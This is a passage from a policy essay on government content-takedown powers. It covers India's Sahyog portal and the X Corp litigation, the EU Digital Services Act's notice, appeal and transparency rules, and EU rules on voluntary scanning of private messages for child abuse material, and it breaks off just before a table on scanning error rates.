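Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act 2000 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, a protection lawyers call safe harbour. Under section 79(3)(b), a platform loses this protection if the government notifies it that someone is using a post for an unlawful purpose and the platform does not promptly remove the post. This threat is written openly into the statute, whereas an American official who makes a similar threat to a platform may be violating the First Amendment.

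Since 2024, officials have been able to send these notices through Sahyog, an online portal whose name means "cooperation" in Hindi. The Home Ministry's cybercrime centre set it up (Hindustan Times, *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained*, 2026). Central ministries, state governments and police forces can use it. According to The Wire (2025), the ministry disclosed the portal's existence during hearings in the Delhi High Court.

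### Two legal routes

The other route is section 69A of the same act, which lets the central government order a platform to block content on a short list of grounds. A company that defies such an order faces criminal penalties. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld this power because of its safeguards, most of which are in the Blocking Rules of 2009. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* lists the safeguards as written reasons, notice to the affected party and review by a committee.

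| | Section 69A | Section 79(3)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A short list, including state security and public order | Those, plus defamation, indecency, contempt of court and anything else a law prohibits |
| Who decides | The central government, after a committee examines the request | Any authorised senior official or senior police officer |
| Author's part | The rules provide for notice and a hearing | None |
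| Later review | A committee of senior officials | A senior civil servant, once a month |
| If the platform refuses | Criminal penalties | Loss of protection from liability |

The section 69A process is not very open. The Blocking Rules require officials to keep requests confidential, and the committees are made up of officials. In April 2026 the Delhi High Court (2026) disposed of one X user's petition by letting him put his request to the government's committee, and it left the IT ministry free to monitor his posts. But an author who learns of a section 69A order can at least invoke a procedure. In their commentary *Due Diligence over Due Process*, the Indian lawyers Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey argue that officials now have a strong incentive to use section 79 instead, because it has no comparable safeguards.

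### How a notice travels through Sahyog

Suppose a state police force wants a platform to remove a video that accuses a local politician of taking bribes. Since 15 November 2025, the notice must come from a Deputy Inspector General or someone more senior, with special authorisation from the government. A ministry's notice must normally come from a Joint Secretary or above.

The notice must state the legal provision, the nature of the unlawful act and the exact address of the video. World Trade Scanner's *India Tightens Content Takedown Rules* reproduces the governing rule, Rule 3(1)(d), which covers defamation and "any information which is prohibited under any law". The officer does not have to convince a judge, hear from the person who posted the video or prove that the accusation is false.

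The portal delivers the notice to the platform, which now has three hours to remove the video. No rule on these notices requires anyone to tell the author. Once a month, a secretary, the most senior civil servant in a department, must check that every notice was necessary and proportionate. The rule gives the author no part in this review. The video may have been down for weeks by then, and the secretary works for the same government that demanded its removal.

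The limits on who may send a notice are an improvement. The ministry introduced them after its own review, which found a need for senior-level accountability and more precise notices, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025). A few weeks earlier, X had complained that "millions of police officers" could issue arbitrary orders through Sahyog. That claim does not describe the amended rules, whether or not it was accurate at the time.

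### 29,118 requests, and how many came through the portal

X received 29,118 government requests to remove content between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, or 91.49%. *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC* reports that the company gave these figures to the Karnataka High Court to rebut the charge that it intended to defy Indian law. The figures support X on that point, but they also show that it complied with most requests even while suing the government. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the posts were unlawful.

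The figures cover government requests of every kind, and no published number shows what share came through Sahyog. The only count of the portal's own traffic comes from *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement* by SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group. The group learned through a freedom-of-information request that officials had sent 179 requests through the portal since it opened, to nine of the 66 companies registered on it. If all 179 had gone to X in those six months, they would make up 0.6% of its total, though the two counts may cover different periods. This rough comparison suggests that Sahyog began as a minor channel, and that X's compliance rate is poor evidence of how platforms treat notices sent through it. Use of the portal may have grown a great deal since then.

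### X Corp v. Union of India

X refused to join Sahyog, although many other large platforms said they were willing. It then asked the Karnataka High Court to rule that the portal is unlawful and that section 79(3)(b) cannot be used to order removals.

X mainly argued that section 79(3)(b) only describes when a platform loses its protection and does not give any official the power to order anything. It said a blocking order must come from a court or go through section 69A, because otherwise officials could escape the safeguards that the Supreme Court had relied on in *Shreya Singhal* by citing a different section. X also objected that a single officer decides what is unlawful, and that the platform must then obey or risk prosecution.

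Section 79(3)(b) is difficult for X because it refers expressly to a platform "being notified by the appropriate Government or its agency", so officials are evidently allowed to notify platforms of something. X replied that this could only mean passing on a court order or an order under section 69A.

Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected the petition on 24 September 2025. He held that X, as an American company, could not invoke Article 19 of the constitution, which guarantees free speech only to citizens. He also rejected X's reliance on Article 14, which protects everyone against arbitrary treatment by the state, because he thought the company's complaint was really about speech.

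He found that *Shreya Singhal* did not settle the matter. That ruling concerned 2011 rules that the government had replaced in 2021, and it drew on a 1997 American precedent that he believed American courts had since moved away from. In his view, sections 69A and 79 are separate mechanisms, and a harmful post would do its damage before officials completed the "rigamarole of procedure" under section 69A. He did not find the rule vague, since other laws define what is unlawful. Because a sample notice to X identified both the post and the criminal provision, he concluded that officials were not acting on a whim. He saw the portal as only an efficient way to deliver such notices.

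The judge discussed AI when he considered the argument that machines, not people, run X's platform. He answered that people design and train algorithms, so the company remains responsible for what those algorithms spread. SFLC.in, which criticises most of the judgment, sees merit in this reasoning.

### What the judgment left unanswered

The judge's most serious omission concerns the rights of the people who write the posts. DigiPub, an association of 92 digital news publishers, joined the case on X's side and pointed out that its members are Indian and do have rights under Article 19. According to SFLC.in, the court never properly addressed this. If platforms cannot rely on their users' rights, the users must go to court themselves, and many will not know that an official was involved in the removal.

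Nagaprasanna's treatment of *Shreya Singhal* is also hard to defend. The government replaced the 2011 rules, but sections 69A and 79 and the Blocking Rules are the same as they were in 2015, and a ministry cannot normally change the meaning of a statute by issuing new rules under it. The Supreme Court had accepted section 69A largely because of the procedure described as "rigamarole". The Blocking Rules also contain an emergency procedure, which Nagaprasanna mentions, so urgency alone does not explain why officials need a route without safeguards.

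JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) objects that Article 14 protects foreign companies too. The judge accepted this, but he was less convincing when he treated X's claim as a disguised free speech claim, because a company can reasonably complain that officials have unchecked discretion over it without claiming any right to speak.

The ruling also contains a tension over whether Sahyog notices are binding. The government told the court that only section 69A allows binding orders to block content, and the judge relied on this when he described Sahyog as an administrative channel. Yet the sample notice directed X to remove a post within 36 hours, and he upheld such notices as lawful orders. If the notices only provided information, a platform could disagree, leave the post up and defend it in court if anyone sued. The government could say that platforms are free to do this, but few companies would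 take the risk for a stranger's post.

### The appeal and the Supreme Court's stay

X appealed on 14 November 2025 (Plumber, 2025, *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal Against Ruling*), and in March 2026 the Karnataka High Court asked the government to respond. The government then asked the Supreme Court to take over X's appeal, DigiPub's appeal, and two Bombay High Court petitions, one by the comedian Kunal Kamra and the other by the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani. On 22 July the Supreme Court put all four cases on hold while it considered the request (*Union of India & Anr. versus Digipub News India Foundation & Ors*, 2026). The Bombay High Court adjourned its two petitions indefinitely on 11 September, according to *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (Benwal, 2026).

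Bringing the cases together makes sense because two high courts might otherwise reach opposite conclusions about a national system. But the order stopped the challenges while leaving the portal running. It also delayed the three cases brought by Indians, who do not face the nationality objection that helped defeat X.

Anand and colleagues found nothing in the Karnataka judgment or the earlier Delhi orders that legally requires X to join the portal. The Gujarat High Court nevertheless directed X to join, and on 14 August the company asked the court to modify that direction (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026).

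### From 36 hours to three

On 10 February 2026 the IT ministry amended its rules for platforms, with effect from 20 February. Platforms must prominently label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video and, where possible, attach permanent metadata that helps to trace them. They may not let anyone remove the labels. Routine good-faith editing is exempt. The ministry dropped a proposal that a label should cover 10% of the image.

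The same amendment cut the time for obeying a government notice or court order from 36 hours to three. The limit is two hours for users' complaints about nudity, impersonation or intimate images published without consent. The three-hour deadline was not in the draft the ministry published for comment in October 2025, according to TelecomLive's *Social media firms must remove ‘unlawful, hurtful’ content within three hours*, so platforms and users could not object to it at that stage.

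The new three-hour limit applies to everything Rule 3(1)(d) covers, including text that an official considers defamatory. The state broadcaster's announcement, News On AIR's *Govt sets 3-Hour deadline for social media platforms* (2026), presented it as a measure against deepfakes.

### The government's case for speed

According to *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026), officials say that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral. They are surely right about some posts. Every hour that a woman's intimate pictures circulate adds to the harm. A fake video of a bank's chief executive can persuade people to hand over their savings within an afternoon, and a false rumour about a murder can start a riot the same evening, so removing either one 36 hours later achieves little.

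There are also reasonable arguments for a central portal. Before Sahyog, police often lacked reliable contact details for companies, several agencies sent duplicate notices, and platforms replied late. The Delhi High Court had said these delays needed to be reduced. Nagaprasanna also cited X's transparency report for August 2025, which he read as showing 31 pending complaints about child sexual exploitation, none of which X had acted on. A single portal also records who asked for what, unlike a phone call from an official.

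*India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government also said it had introduced tools to detect deepfakes, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak. Such tools can help show that a video is artificial, but they cannot show that it is unlawful, since satire may be artificial too.

These arguments justify a short deadline for fraud, intimate images and incitement during a riot. They are much weaker for defamation, because a court may take months to decide whether an accusation is true. The government's lawyer described the purpose of notices broadly to the Karnataka court, and his examples of unlawful information included "defaming the Nation" and "showing the Nation in a poor state". A news report about hunger or police violence could easily fit the second description.

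### Why three hours favours automatic removal

To check a notice properly, a platform needs someone who reads the language, understands the law cited and can look into the facts. X received 29,118 requests in six months, or about one every nine minutes, day and night. That would be manageable if they arrived evenly, but notices are likely to come in bursts, during an election or a riot. If 120 arrived at once and each took half an hour to check, the platform would have 60 hours of work. Two reviewers on duty around the clock could finish within a 36-hour deadline, but a three-hour deadline would require 20 qualified people at once, perhaps in the middle of the night.

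It could hire them, but it has little reason to. Let p be the probability that the post is unlawful, L the cost to the platform of wrongly leaving it up, and c the cost of wrongly taking it down. A platform that wants to minimise its expected costs will remove the post when:

p > c / (c + L)

For a single user's post, c is tiny, as Balkin argued, while L may include a prosecution. If L is 99 times as large as c, the company will remove anything with more than a 1% chance of being unlawful.

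A longer deadline gives the platform time to lower p, though it does not change this threshold. A reviewer may start with a 10% suspicion about the bribery video, find a court record that supports the accusation, and end up below 1%, so the video stays up. If the three hours run out before the reviewer finds the record, the suspicion is still 10% and the platform removes the video. The loss therefore falls mainly on lawful posts that take time to verify, which probably include a lot of journalism.

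A company that expects to remove nearly everything officials list has little reason not to automate the removals. This doesn't require AI, because the notice gives the post's address, but AI can help find copies and altered versions. A platform could also train a classifier on the kinds of posts officials have reported and run it on every new post, so that it can act before any notice arrives. The February rules encourage this by expanding platforms' duty to look for unlawful AI-generated material themselves, as Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* explains. Such a classifier would face the base-rate problem, and counts of government notices would not include its mistakes.

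AI could also help a platform resist removal notices. A current language model needs only seconds to compare a post with the provision cited in a notice, and it can pick out the weakest notices for a lawyer to review. This would make the three-hour limit much less damaging, but only at a company that wanted reasons to refuse.

This argument rests on incentives. No published figures show how much more platforms in India have automated since February, or how many lawful posts they have removed as a result. In August, six months after it cut the time available for human judgement by more than 90%, the government asked Meta to keep its human reviewers. That request is some indirect evidence for the argument.

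### Telling the author

Singh's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (August 2026) described journalists, activists and political parties whose posts had disappeared after section 79(3)(b) notices, with little explanation and few ways to object. They can ask the platform to reconsider, but the platform did not make the accusation and may not want to argue with the official who did.

The IT ministry has since partly addressed this complaint. In an advisory reported on 2 December, it asked platforms to share government takedown notices with the users affected, including the action taken and the alleged violation (Hindustan Times, *Tell users about takedown notices*, 2026). If platforms comply, Indian authors will be able to see which law an official invoked and challenge the notice in court, which British and Israeli users generally cannot do. However, an advisory is weaker than a rule, and European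 Union law already requires notice to users. The advisory also does not cover orders under section 69A, so users may now learn more about a section 79 notice than about a section 69A order, even though the section 69A procedure was supposed to protect them better.

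## European Union: removal rules that require published records

In October 2022 the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms to tell users when they restrict a post and why, and to file those reasons in a public database. India's IT ministry has so far only advised platforms to give users similar notice. The Act governs how officials, platforms and users deal with posts that may be illegal, while other EU laws and those of the member states determine which speech is illegal.

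National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators supervise most platforms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, leads supervision of the largest, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

### One video, from order to court

Suppose the video from the Indian example, which accuses a local politician of taking bribes, appears on a large platform in Austria, and the politician says it is defamatory. A court, or any other authority with the legal power to do so, could order the platform to remove it. Under Article 9, the authority has to cite its legal basis, explain why the video is illegal, give its exact location and say how the platform and the author can challenge the order. The order may cover no more territory than is strictly necessary, and the platform has to tell the author about it. An Indian section 79 notice gives the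 author no route of appeal. The EU can be stricter than India on speed, since a separate regulation gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an order.

The politician could instead report the video himself, because Article 16 lets anyone notify a platform of content they consider illegal. The platform may disagree. If it ignores the notice, it can lose its protection from liability, but only if a careful company could see that the content was illegal "without a detailed legal examination". The Indian rule has no such exception. Nobody can tell from the video alone whether an accusation of bribery is false, so under the EU rule the platform can leave it up while someone checks the facts.

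Under Article 22, a national coordinator awards trusted flagger status to bodies that have expertise in illegal content, work accurately and objectively, and are independent of platforms. They do not have to be independent of governments, and the Act's preamble lists police units as possible candidates. Frontex, the border agency, plans to apply and may well qualify. But trusted flaggers get priority only for reports of illegal content, whereas the British unit could also report lawful posts that appeared to break a platform's terms. Trusted flaggers must also publish a yearly report on their notices, and a coordinator can withdraw the status from a flagger that is often wrong.

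If the platform removes the video after a notice, Article 17 requires it to send the author a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* explains that the statement must be clear and specific and refer to a law or a term of service. It must also state whether a notice prompted the decision and whether software was used to detect the video or decide on its removal. The platform names the sender of the notice only where strictly necessary, so the author may learn that somebody reported her video but not that it was the police.

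A user whose post is removed then has six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and Article 20 forbids the platform to decide the complaint by software alone. Under Article 21 she can also take the dispute to an outside body certified by a coordinator. The platform pays the fees if she wins, but it is not bound by the body's decision. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People with strong cases are more likely to go this far, so the figure does not mean that half of all removals are wrong. She can go to court at any stage. If an official order caused the removal, she has to challenge the authority that issued it, using whatever appeal the order names.

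Platforms have not always made these rights easy to use. In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over how Facebook and Instagram handled reports of illegal content and appeals. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promised improvements legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out, by which time the largest platforms will have been under these duties for more than three and a half years.

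### Crises and systemic risks

Other parts of the Act let the Commission influence how a whole service works. Article 36 applies to crises that seriously threaten public security or public health. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require the largest platforms to assess how far their services contribute to the threat and to act against it for an initial period of up to three months. Each platform chooses its own measures, and the Commission must publish its decision. If British officials had used a power like this during the Southport riots, the public would have known at once. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36 yet, and the article does not prevent officials from emailing platforms instead.

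Articles 34 and 35 give the Commission more lasting influence. They require the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks" every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The risks listed in *Digital Services Act* (Peers 2026) include the spread of illegal content, harm to human rights, and "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". A company that does too little can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and almost any political falsehood could have some foreseeable effect on an election. A cautious platform may therefore tighten its rules on lawful speech, even if no official has named a specific post.

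The Act tries to prevent this by including freedom of expression among the rights that platforms must not endanger, which makes excessive removal a systemic risk too. Whether this works depends on whether regulators more often punish platforms for removing too much or too little. The board of national regulators has stressed that systemic risks concern design and large-scale effects, not individual posts, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. In 2026 the Commission brought ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the rules for the largest services (covered in Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*), so a chatbot's maker must now assess these risks too.

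### Twenty-one million decisions a day

In the 180 days to early September 2026, 367 platforms filed about 3.8 billion statements of reasons, or 21 million a day, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. Software alone made 43% of the decisions. The Commission's overview does not include the share of items that software detected.

Most of these decisions probably have nothing to do with opinions. Maynard finds in *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly* that a few marketplaces account for most of the total, above all Google Shopping, which delists hundreds of millions of products a month. The 43% may therefore reflect online shopping more than social media.

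For social media, the best evidence is an audit by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. They compared all 630.27 million statements that eight large platforms filed in the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports, which had to follow a common EU template for the first time. The two sources describe the same decisions, so they should roughly agree. The table shows decisions that platforms made on their own initiative under their terms of service, and decisions that followed a trusted flagger's notice.

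| Platform | Own initiative: database | Own initiative: report | Trusted flaggers: database | Trusted flaggers: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 809 | 1,116 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 208 | 476 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | none | none |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | none | 362 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 390 | 407 |
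| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 163 | 120 |
| X | none | 20.87 million | none | 922 |
| YouTube (own-initiative figures exclude adverts) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 1 | 84 |

In the database, trusted flaggers prompted 1,571 of the 630 million decisions, or about one in 400,000. The figure in the reports is 3,487, more than twice as high but still a tiny share. Notices from others led to about 2.3 million decisions in the database, roughly 0.4%. Even that number is doubtful, because it includes 1.76 million decisions by Snapchat, whose own report lists 2,961.

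On Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and TikTok, more than 99% of the statements concern decisions the platform took on its own initiative under its own terms. An official who persuades one of these companies to change its terms could affect far more posts than all trusted flaggers combined.

### Missing, vague and contradictory entries

Article 24(5) requires platforms to submit their statements "without undue delay". Trujillo and colleagues found that X filed almost nothing during the first 56 days of the period, and that its median delay was 30.9 days. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days. Many of the submitted statements are too vague to be useful. Meta filed more than three-quarters of its statements under the content type "other", and Pinterest filed all of its statements that way.

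Some entries are hard to believe. X filed about 218,000 statements and labelled nearly all of them as synthetic media. It recorded that people had handled practically all of this material on the day it was posted, without any automation. Facebook and Instagram marked none of their decisions as fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automation, while TikTok marked 91% of its decisions that way. These entries are too unreliable for ranking the platforms by how much they rely on AI.

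The platforms also have to publish how accurate their automated systems are. YouTube reported 98.92% accuracy for users' videos and other content, but said its system caught only 0.15% of the material it should have caught. The second figure may be a mistake, but the two are compatible if violations are rare, because accuracy also counts the permitted content that the system correctly leaves alone. Facebook reported accuracy that rounds to 100% and said its system caught 52% of what it should have. Each of the eight platforms said that at least 86% of its flags were correct. Outsiders cannot check these figures from the database, because a statement of reasons contains neither the post nor a link to it.

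These problems have lasted since the database opened in September 2023. An earlier audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), examined all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in its first 100 days. It checked them for internal consistency and against the platforms' reports, and found the most contradictions in X's data. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) combined legal and empirical analysis. Trujillo and colleagues summarise this and related work as showing that platforms mostly cited their terms of service without saying which provision the user had broken. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the reporting forms, which allow a platform to comply formally while disclosing very little.

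The database would have large gaps even if every platform filled it in honestly. It leaves out official removal orders, because Article 17 does not apply to them, so it cannot show what share of removals officials ordered. Platforms count those orders in separate reports, by country and type of content, as Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes. Neither source records officials' phone calls, meetings or requests to change a rule. If an official persuades a platform to ban a new kind of post, the database will list every removal under that ban as the platform's own decision.

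### The charge that Europe exports censorship

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee say that much of the Commission's power lies in such meetings. The committee's report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), draws on documents that its chairman, Jim Jordan, subpoenaed from technology companies. It accuses the Commission of censoring Americans by using more than 100 meetings over a decade to push platforms into changing their worldwide rules. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, also described the Commission's fine against X as "censoring Americans", according to The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Debate Behind a €120 Million Fine* (2026).

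Some of the committee's documents are hard to dismiss. TikTok changed its worldwide guidelines in 2024 and described the changes in an internal paper as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act (DSA)". The new rules covered "media presented out of context", which is often legal. In 2023 Google staff wrote that companies did not really have a choice about joining the Commission's supposedly voluntary forums. In December 2022 Commission officials asked several platforms for a written answer about an American documentary on vaccines, and YouTube replied that it had removed the film. The Act's duties were approaching but did not yet apply to YouTube, so the request looks like a referral of the British kind.

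The clearest threat came in August 2024, when Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, wrote to X's owner, Elon Musk, before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on the platform. Breton warned that the Commission would not hesitate to make full use of its "toolbox" if the broadcast had harmful effects in the EU. An American court applying the four-factor test would have found that Breton had authority over X and had mentioned adverse consequences. The Commission distanced itself from the letter and has not fined X over the interview.

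Other evidence is weaker than the committee suggests. The committee presents a 2023 handbook from a Commission forum as a guide to suppressing populism and political satire, but according to its title, the handbook covers borderline content related to violent extremism. The committee also reports that the Commission told platforms in May 2025 that "continuous review of [global] community guidelines" was a best practice, but the committee added the word "global".

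The Commission called the report "pure nonsense". Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said Meta had taken 24.5 million moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 and had reversed almost 30% of them, which he credited to the Act (Thomas (2026), in *Is the EU really censoring Americans, interfering in elections*). Facebook and Instagram filed about 237 million own-initiative statements in the next six months, so 24.5 million cannot be the total if the database is even roughly right. Regnier may have meant the decisions that users challenged. Either way, about seven million reversals benefit users, but they are not evidence against an accusation about what officials said in meetings.

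Claes de Vreese, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, gave Thomas a more direct answer. He had been invited to two of the meetings but did not attend. He said that one with the Dutch regulator was never secret because its details were online. He also argued that American companies choose to apply European rules worldwide. The committee replies in effect that the companies have little choice, since separate rules for each country are expensive, require data on users' locations and are easy to evade with a virtual private network.

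Platforms can block a single post in one country, and Article 9 is written on the assumption that they will. Running two sets of guidelines is harder, especially if the company trains its classifiers and reviewers on one set. The Act probably affects what some Americans can post, more through companies' commercial decisions than through EU legal orders.

### What the Commission has punished

In January 2026 the committee published the Commission's confidential decision on X, which is the best evidence against the committee's own broadest claim. Jackson and Szóka (2026) are open critics of the committee, but they use the text of the decision in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision* to show that the €120 million fine was for three breaches. X had sold "verified" checkmarks in a way that could deceive users (Article 25), kept an inadequate archive of adverts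 (Article 39) and obstructed researchers (Article 40). None of these breaches depended on what any post said. The Commission accepted X's corrective measures on 15 July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

The second fine was €200 million, against Temu, a Chinese shopping site, for assessing risks poorly (Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*). On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures. Neither case appears to involve political censorship.

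A preliminary finding against TikTok on 6 November 2026 comes closer to affecting lawful speech. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the Commission objects to TikTok's recommendation system drawing users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Many such videos are legal, and a remedy would probably reduce their audience. But the Commission objects to the endless repetition of a subject, whatever opinion the videos express.

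The investigation closest to the committee's charge concerns X's handling of illegal content and its measures against disinformation. Peers noted in February 2026 that the Commission had not reached even a preliminary finding on these questions. A fine for failing to reduce lawful falsehoods would strengthen the critics' case considerably. Regnier points to a case that counts against the critics' view, an investigation into whether Meta was secretly reducing the reach of political posts.

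EU courts have not ruled on the censorship charge. Amazon argued that the special rules for the largest platforms violated several fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, and lost in the General Court, the EU's lower court. The judges accepted that requiring Amazon to offer recommendations without profiling limited its expression, but found the limit proportionate, partly because European law protects commercial speech less than political speech. That reasoning would not automatically justify pressure on political posts. The same court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission charged TikTok and Meta for 2023. Appeals in all three cases were pending in February 2026.

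X's case may address the question more directly. The company has asked the General Court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department announced on 24 September 2026 that it had applied to support X (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The US government has also applied pressure through State Department sanctions and visa restrictions on foreign regulators, researchers and campaigners, according to Jahangir and Jackson (2026), in *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe’s Digital Regulations?*.

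### Letting researchers look

Researchers could test many of these competing claims. Article 40(12) requires the largest platforms to let qualified researchers use publicly visible data, a duty X breached. Article 40(4) also lets researchers vetted by a national coordinator request non-public data, and the detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Research under either provision must concern systemic risks in the EU.

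The second kind of access matters more here, because nobody can study removed posts by looking at what is still online. With a random sample of posts TikTok removed before and after its 2024 guideline change, researchers could estimate how many were lawful and whether one political side lost more of them, and the results could embarrass the committee, the Commission or TikTok.

Platforms have often made access difficult for researchers. According to Jackson and Szóka, the X decision describes unaffordable fees, burdensome applications and rejections that the law does not permit. They read the decision as an objection to X turning away American researchers who wanted to study risks in Europe, whereas the committee complained that the EU was seeking American data. By February 2026 the Commission had also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access. American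 visa restrictions are another obstacle for foreign researchers, and a coalition of researchers is challenging the restrictions in court.

Article 40 gives access to the platforms' data but not to the Commission's files. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the Commission did not publish the X decision itself and presumes that the evidence it collects in such cases should stay confidential. Much of the public evidence about the Commission's private dealings with platforms comes from Jordan's subpoenas. He will lose the power to issue them in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. Jahangir and Jackson report that the committee's next chairman, Jamie Raskin, has persistently opposed Jordan's campaign.

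## European Union: scanning private messages for child abuse material

Private messages in the EU come under the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which is older than the Digital Services Act and makes communications confidential. The Digital Services Act mostly concerns what people publish. Under the directive, a company that carries messages may not normally examine their contents, even by machine. In 2021 the EU made a temporary exception that lets messaging and email services search messages for child sexual abuse and report what they find. Searching is voluntary, and EU governments and the European Parliament have argued since 2022 about whether to make it mandatory.

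### Fingerprints, classifiers and grooming scores

The most reliable method is hash matching, which compares pictures with a list of known abuse images. Child-protection organisations verify each image and store a code for it, called a hash. Nobody can rebuild a picture from its hash. According to the European Commission, the most widely used tool is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. It gives similar pictures similar hashes, so it can recognise a resized copy.

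Classifiers, which look for new abuse pictures, learn from labelled examples. The software estimates the probability that a picture shows abuse and flags the picture if the estimate is above a threshold set by the company. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent photographs, such as a parent's picture of a child in the bath.

Text tools scan messages for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse the child. They score each conversation on signs such as an age gap and certain patterns of wording, and moderators read those with high scores. EU law allows such tools only if they merely detect patterns and cannot "deduce the substance of the content". This protects privacy but may rule out the most accurate technology. A current language model can often distinguish a clumsy joke between teenagers from an adult's approach to a child, but it does so by analysing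 the meaning of the messages.

### From a message to a police file

Under the law now in force, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), an email service can report a match with a known abuse image before anyone at the company has opened the picture, though the scanning system must have human oversight. If a classifier flags a new image or a text tool flags a conversation, a person must confirm the suspicion before the company reports it.

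The report goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private American non-profit. US law requires American providers to tell NCMEC about apparent child abuse they find, though not to look for it. NCMEC works out which country the case concerns and forwards the report. Its staff do not necessarily open every file.

German reports go to the federal criminal police, the BKA, whose staff decide whether the material is criminal under German law, locate the suspect and pass the case to the local police. A BKA employee may therefore be the first person to look at what the suspect sent.

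If a company closes a user's account, it must tell the user how to complain. The temporary law does not require anyone to tell the user if the company only reports them, or if the police look at their messages and find no crime.

### How the exception lapsed and came back

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law. *Legal provisions of COM(2022)209* (2022) sets out duties to detect, report and remove abuse material, and provides for a new EU Centre on Child Sexual Abuse. The proposal would have allowed a court or independent authority to order a service, even an encrypted one, to scan its users' messages for known abuse images, new ones or grooming.

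Neither of the EU's two legislative bodies accepted this proposal. Parliament decided in November 2023 that scanning orders should cover only people or groups under reasonable suspicion and should exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The Council, which represents the governments, took until November 2025 to agree to drop compulsory scanning and propose making the voluntary exception permanent. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes the dispute as one between voluntary scanning of all users and compulsory scanning of suspects.

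Meanwhile, talks on extending the temporary exception broke down on 16 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail with legal vacuum expected* (2026). Parliament rejected the proposed extension ten days later, and the exception expired on 3 April. Lawmakers could not legally extend a law that had already expired, so they had to pass a new one, according to Tar's *Online platforms could regain EU legal basis to voluntarily detect child abuse* (2026).

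Parliament voted on 9 July to exclude end-to-end encrypted chats (Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026)). EU governments accepted this on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining (Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026)). The new law, Regulation 2026/1881, was published on 28 July (Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026)), so it took effect on 31 July.

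The temporary regulation allows services to scan unencrypted messages and email, but not audio, until 3 April 2028. It does not require them to scan anything, and it excludes WhatsApp and Signal because they encrypt messages end to end (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)). Negotiators on the permanent law met on 29 September without reaching a deal, according to *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026) by Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning. Encrypted services could still lose their exclusion, because the Council says that accepting it in the temporary law does not settle its position on the permanent one (CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026)).

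### Error rates that measure different things

Five companies reported on their scanning for 2023 and 2024, but none gave a separate error rate for each technology. The figures below come from the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), its second evaluation of the exception.

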